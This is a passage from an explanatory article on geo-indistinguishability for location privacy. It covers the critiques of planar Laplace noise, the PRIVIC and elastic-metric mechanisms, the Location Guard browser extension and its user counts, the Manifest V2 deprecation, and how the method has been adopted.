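For the user in Paris and two places 200 m apart, this minimum error rate is 20%, so the adversary may be right up to 80% of the time. To limit the adversary to being right 60% of the time, the factor has to fall from 4 to 1.5. The average noise is then about five times the protected radius, or 1 km for a radius of 200 m, and one in twenty reported locations is more than 2.3 km from the true one. Oya and colleagues consider this loss of accuracy acceptable for a weather forecast but not for finding something nearby.

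Remapping reduces the average loss to about three times the radius, but 5% of reports still land more than about ten times the radius away. At 6.67 per km, close to the Paris setting, Oya and colleagues found that remapping cut the average loss on Gowalla from 300 m to 159 m. This gain is much larger than the 16% above. Oya and colleagues sampled individual check-ins, whereas Chatzikokolakis and colleagues averaged over users, so frequent users of popular places probably counted for more in Oya's result. A restaurant search benefits less than the average suggests, because the search radius depends on the distance within which 95% of reports fall. Remapping reduced that distance only from 711 m to 565 m, which would shrink the area searched to find restaurants within 300 m by about 27%.

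The arithmetic is correct and follows directly from the definition. Oya and colleagues attribute the problem to the setting differential privacy was designed for. A little noise can hide one person in a count over a large database, but a location report depends entirely on one person. Limiting the factor to 1.01 within 100 m, which is practical for some database counts, would require noise that moves the report by 20 km on average.

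Oya and colleagues' other objection concerns average protection. In 2013, Andrés and colleagues compared the planar Laplace mechanism with cloaking and Shokri's mechanism, measuring privacy by the adversary's error in metres. They claimed that planar Laplace offered the best privacy among mechanisms that do not depend on the prior. Oya and colleagues instead measured how often the adversary chooses wrongly between two places, and compared planar Laplace noise with Gaussian noise and with noise spread evenly over a circle. At the same quality loss, both alternatives led to more wrong choices, except where the adversary was right more than 90% of the time. The results are compatible, but the 2013 claim holds only for the mechanisms in that test.

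A calculation for the Paris user shows the size of the difference. It assumes two equally likely places 200 m apart and an average loss of 289 m for each of the three kinds of noise.

| Noise | Adversary's average chance of a wrong choice | Reports that leave the adversary more than 80% sure | Distance that covers 95% of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planar Laplace | 30% | none | 690 m |
| Gaussian | 33% | 14% | 560 m |
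| Even over a circle | 35% | 29% | 420 m |

Gaussian noise is slightly better on average and has fewer distant reports, but one report in seven breaks the 80% limit. With circular noise, 29% of reports could have come from only one of the two places, so they identify it with certainty. Someone who wants to hide a single visit to a clinic has good reason to prefer Laplace noise, but someone who cares about typical accuracy and protection does not.

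The same critics show that averages can also mislead badly. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, also from 2017, Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González describe a "coin" mechanism that reports either the exact location or a fixed central point. Suppose that always reporting the centre would give an average quality loss of 3 km. A phone that sends the exact location 90% of the time and the centre otherwise has an average loss of 300 m. The adversary's average error is also 300 m, the highest possible for that loss, although nine reports in ten reveal the user's exact location. Oya and colleagues also prove that remapping makes any mechanism optimal by this measure. The equality between the adversary's error and the quality loss is therefore weak evidence of privacy. Geo-indistinguishability does rule out the coin mechanism, because a user anywhere else would have zero probability of reporting that exact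 location.

Oya and colleagues add that the guarantee rules out any limit on how far a report can land from the user. This is true if the limit is a circle around the user's true location. If the phone never reported a point more than 1 km away, a point 950 m from one place and 1,050 m from its neighbour could be reported only from the first, which the guarantee forbids. Truncating reports to a fixed region, such as a city, keeps the guarantee and limits the loss to the width of that region, but a report can still land too far from the user to be useful.

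Palamidessi and her colleagues had already offered two partial answers, remapping and a wider search whose results the phone then filters. Oya and colleagues themselves list the wider search as a possible solution. Neither answer changes the 80% limit, which only a smaller ε can lower. The criticism did not displace the method, which Mishra and colleagues still describe as the de facto standard where users have no trusted party to collect their data.

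### Collecting locations for statistics

Palamidessi later took up a mechanism that the critics had also recommended. In *PRIVIC*, Biswas and Palamidessi (2022) consider a provider that wants to know how many people are in each part of a city, without learning where each person is. They use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm from information theory, which minimises the average information that a report gives about the true location for a given quality loss. The probability that a phone at x reports z is proportional to e^(−βd(x,z)) multiplied by how often phones report z overall. Oya and colleagues had proved that this mechanism satisfies geo-indistinguishability with ε = 2β.

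The second factor draws reports towards busy places, which helps people in isolated ones. Biswas and Palamidessi created an "island" in a map of Paris by emptying the cells around one location. Planar Laplace reports from the island mostly landed in the empty area, where nobody else could have been. The new mechanism placed reports in crowded areas nearby while meeting the same formal guarantee.

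The calculation needs the distribution the provider is trying to learn. PRIVIC therefore starts by assuming every place is equally likely, collects a round of noisy reports, estimates the distribution from them and recomputes the mechanism for the next round. On Gowalla data, the estimates settled after 15 rounds in Paris and 8 in San Francisco. At strict privacy settings, this mechanism gave more accurate population estimates than planar Laplace noise.

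The dependence on other people's reports is also a weakness. When Biswas and Palamidessi simulated users who falsely claimed to be on the island, the mechanism began to treat it as a busy place and sent more of the honest users' reports there. In one of their two settings, 10% to 20% of users made false reports, and the island became easier to identify as that share rose.

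## The Location Guard extension and wider adoption

Palamidessi's group also built the planar Laplace mechanism into Location Guard, a free, open-source browser extension that adds noise to the location a website receives. Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Stronati described it in *Location Guard*, a short paper for a 2015 workshop on privacy tools.

### How the extension works

A website gets the user's position by calling a browser function, getCurrentPosition. When a page loads, Location Guard inserts code that replaces this function before the page's own code runs. The browser still asks the user for permission. If the user agrees, the extension obtains the true position, adds planar Laplace noise and passes the noisy point to the website. The website needs no changes because it still receives ordinary coordinates.

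The extension has three preset privacy levels (low, medium and high) and uses medium for every site unless the user changes it. Someone might choose low for a map and high for a weather forecast. A slider adjusts the noise at each level, and two circles on a map show the effect. Places inside the red circle are hard to tell apart from the true location, and the reported point will probably fall inside the blue one. For the user in Paris, the red circle would have a radius of 200 m, and the blue one would have a radius of 690 m and a 95% chance of containing the reported point.

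The developers overstate the guarantee in the Location Guard FAQ, where they tell users that the reported point gives a website no information for distinguishing between places in the protected area. With a factor of 4, a report can be four times as likely from one place as from another, which can take a website from even odds between the two to 80% for one of them. The developers also warn that a website can use background knowledge. If the protected area covers a lake with one small island, for example, the website can guess that the user is on the island. In such cases, the developers recommend a higher privacy level or refusing the request.

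Users can also choose a fixed location, which the extension sends every time. This reveals nothing about the true position, but it doesn't help users find a nearby restaurant. In this mode the browser does not look up the true position.

To add noise, Location Guard needs the user's real position, which the browser typically finds by sending a list of nearby wifi access points to a provider such as Google. Location Guard therefore hides the exact position from the website but not from that provider. The website also sees the user's IP address, which usually reveals the city or postcode. This adds little in a restaurant search, where the noisy point reveals the city anyway, but it can show that a fixed location in another country is false. The developers recommend Tor, a network that hides IP addresses, for people who need that protection. Location Guard does not cover phone apps outside the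 browser, which Chatzikokolakis and colleagues acknowledged were the most popular way to use online services on a smartphone.

To make it harder for a website to estimate the true location by averaging repeated reports, the extension stores each noisy point for a set time and returns the same point to any further requests in that period. Repeating the point reveals nothing more about the true location, because the timing doesn't depend on whether the user has moved. However, this only slows the averaging down. If the user set the storage time to one hour, a website that requested the location every minute would need just over four days to collect 100 different points from someone at home, instead of under two hours. A user who had walked a kilometre within the hour would also get results for the old location.

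### One noise level for city and countryside

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in their own tool, which is that the user has to choose the privacy level without regard to where they are. A 200 m radius in central Paris contains many homes, shops and offices, but in the countryside it may contain only a single farmhouse, so the same noise protects very little there.

The same three researchers had already proposed a solution in *Constructing elastic distinguishability metrics for location privacy* (Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Stronati, 2015). They replace straight-line distance in the definition with a distance that depends on the surroundings. They observe that people usually want to hide what their coordinates reveal about them, rather than the coordinates themselves, and that a place reveals less when many people and businesses are nearby.

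They divide the Paris region into 562,500 locations about 100 m apart and give each one a "privacy mass":

m(x) = a + b q(x)

Here q(x) is a score for the shops, restaurants and buildings around x, taken from OpenStreetMap, a public map database. They choose a so that a circle of radius 3 km in empty country has a mass of 1, and b so that an average circle of radius 300 m in the city also has a mass of 1. The smaller circle has 1% of the area of the larger one, so 99% of its mass comes from shops, restaurants and buildings.

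The new distance, written D(x,x′), takes the place of εd(x,x′), so the permitted factor between two locations is e^D. For every location x and every level l, the places with D(x,x′) ≤ l must have a total mass of at least

(l / ln 2)²

The places within a factor of 2 of any location must therefore have a mass of at least 1, and those within a factor of 4 a mass of at least 4. An algorithm builds a distance that meets this requirement:

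1. Start with no links between locations, so that an adversary could tell any two of them apart with certainty.
2. For each location, add up the mass m of the places already within its current level, and set the new level to l = ln 2 × √m.
3. Link the location to the nearest place on the map that is not yet within this level, and give the link the length l.
4. Repeat until all locations reach a preset maximum level, apart from some at the edge of the map. D is the length of the shortest route along the links.

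In a busy street the mass adds up quickly, so only the nearest places need short links. In open country it adds up slowly, so a location gets short links to places kilometres away. The phone then reports z with probability proportional to e^(−D(x,z)/2). The exponent is halved because the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 now varies between locations, and that variation can use up half of the permitted factor.

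In tests with Gowalla and Brightkite check-ins, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues found that this mechanism gave adequate privacy both in central Paris and in a suburb, while planar Laplace noise did not. The result depends on how well the score measures privacy. The score increases with the number of shops and buildings but not with their variety, so a street with 50 restaurants can score as well as one with 25 restaurants and 25 shops. The researchers left accounting for variety to later work.

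The elastic metric can also protect places the user visits every day. The user draws a "fence" around home, and the distance between any two points inside it becomes zero. When the user is inside the fence, the phone reports random points from that area. It chooses them the same way wherever the user is within the fence, so even thousands of reports do not narrow down the address. However, the provider always knows whether the user is inside the fence.

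### Why Location Guard did not use it

Building the metric for the Paris region took about a day on a rented server, and the result was a 58 MB file. The paper on the metric presents this as practical, with a server doing the calculation and phones downloading the part they need. The developers of Location Guard, which runs entirely in the browser, considered the preparation too heavy for the extension.

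They looked at a simpler version that divides the map into large areas, such as parks and residential districts, and sets a noise level for each. But if the phone picks the level from the true location, the noise reveals which area the user is in. Suppose the phone protects a radius of 200 m in town and 2 km outside it, and two neighbours live a few metres apart on either side of the boundary. A report that lands next to their homes is about 100 times as likely to come from the neighbour on the town side, whose noise is concentrated close to home. A report 3 km away is more than a million times as likely to come from the neighbour outside town. Geo-indistinguishability requires both ratios to be close to 1.

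Chatzikokolakis and colleagues proposed drawing a first noisy point at a fixed noise level and using it to choose the noise level for the reported location. The choice reveals no more than the first point does. But both draws use the true location, so their values of ε add up, and near a boundary the first point may land in the wrong area. The researchers were still testing sources of map data in 2015. The store descriptions of Location Guard's latest version, from 2022, do not mention the feature.

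### Users, and whether the extension still runs

Location Guard grew far beyond its first users, mostly in Chrome. The Chrome Web Store listed 300,000 users in March 2025 and 100,000 in July 2026. The table compares the April 2015 numbers from the developers' paper with the latest from the extension's pages on Firefox Browser Add-ons, Microsoft Edge Add-ons and the Chrome Web Store.

| Browser | April 2015 | Latest figure | Does the original still run? |
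|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 8,849 active users | 100,000 (July 2026) | No |
| Firefox | 7,084 active users | 17,175 (September 2026) | Yes, as far as the browser's rules go |
| Edge | – | over 20,000 (November 2025) | Microsoft is switching it off during 2026 |

The paper also counted 3,086 downloads for the Opera browser.

The developers last updated the extension in March 2022, and it still uses Manifest V2, an older set of rules for browser extensions. According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, Chrome disabled these extensions for all users in July 2025, and Google scheduled the last of them for removal from its store on 31 August 2026. Most of the 100,000 copies that Google still counted in July 2026 had therefore probably stopped working. Microsoft (2026) began switching off Manifest V2 extensions in Edge in August and aims to finish by the end of the year, with company-managed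 computers to follow in early 2027.

Firefox is the exception. Mozilla wrote in *Manifest V3 & Manifest V2 (March 2024 update)* (2024) that it had no plans to drop the older format, and in August 2026 Android Authority still listed Firefox among the browsers that support it. Mozilla's store still offered Location Guard in September 2026, including for Android phones.

Other people have published replacements. A publisher called "Master Tools" offers *Location Guard (V3)* on the Chrome Web Store, which showed 100,000 users for it in April 2026. The extension was last updated in January 2025. Its description repeats the original's almost word for word, but nothing on the page links it to the original developers. The original needs access to the user's data on all websites to replace the location function. A copy that works the same way needs the same access, so its users have to trust a publisher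 with no known connection to the research.

The other replacement, *Location Guard Ng (UserScript)*, is listed on npm and was written by a developer known as Sukka. A userscript is a small program that a separate extension, such as Tampermonkey, runs on web pages. Sukka credits the 2013 paper for the method. Settings for individual sites had not yet been added. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the project dates from September 2024 and had no recorded changes after that month as of the last check in January 2025.

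### Adoption in research and industry

The 2013 paper has had more lasting influence in research. Palamidessi and her coauthors presented it at the ACM CCS conference, which gave them its Test of Time Award in November 2023. Academic Influence's *Catuscia Palamidessi* page showed 956 citations for the paper in May 2026. The count is undated, so the current number may be considerably higher.

In their 2017 paper on remapping, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues list several tools that use the planar Laplace mechanism as their basis or as one component. These include the location-privacy tools LP-Guardian and LP-Doctor, a system for finding nearby friends, and a plugin for the mapping software QGIS. The researchers suggest that the mechanism spread because it is efficient. All the applications they knew of used planar Laplace noise without the optimisation that makes reports more accurate.

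More recent work applies the definition to other kinds of location. Passah, de Lamare and Chorti (2026), in *Channel Chart Location Privacy Based on Geo-Indistinguishability*, study "channel charts", which are maps that a mobile network can build from radio signals alone. A neural network places phones with similar signals close together on the chart, which has no street names or coordinates. This gives some privacy, but someone who knows the real positions of a few points can work out how the chart corresponds to the physical area.

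Passah and colleagues therefore apply the same inequality to distances on the chart. They test ordinary planar Laplace noise and a version stretched to follow the local shape of the chart. The base station adds the noise before it sends positions to an outside service, so users must trust the network operator, which the original method did not require. Passah and colleagues also cite newer methods that adjust the protection to the sensitivity of a place, such as a home or a shopping centre. These methods address the same weakness as the elastic metric.

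There is no clear evidence that any large company or phone operating system uses geo-indistinguishability. Neither the 2017 list nor the 2026 overview of related work includes one, although a company could use the method without announcing it. *Metric-based local differential privacy for statistical applications* (2018) describes local differential privacy as especially successful at companies such as Apple and Google. Local differential privacy also adds noise on the user's device, but it doesn't account for distance, so the results become useful only when a company combines data from a very large number of people.

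### Palamidessi's case for obfuscation

Palamidessi and her coauthors have argued that people need such tools because service providers have little reason to protect their users. The 2017 paper mentions men who used GPS or phone apps to track women, and California divorce cases that used location records as evidence of a spouse's movements. In their 2014 paper, Bordenabe and colleagues, including Palamidessi, reject as misleading the common idea that people who use location services are willing to give up their privacy. They argue that the only alternative is not to use the service, and cite the use of Location Guard as evidence that people do care about their privacy.

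The first part of the argument is convincing. If a restaurant search accepts only an exact position, someone who shares theirs has not shown that they value privacy less than the search. The user numbers are weaker evidence, because people who install a privacy extension already care about privacy, and we can infer little about everyone else from even 300,000 of them.

Bordenabe and colleagues also point out that obfuscation needs no cooperation from the service provider, since the user's browser or operating system can add the noise. Location Guard worked with existing websites for this reason. But it depended on the browser makers, and it stopped working in Chrome when Google changed the rules for extensions.
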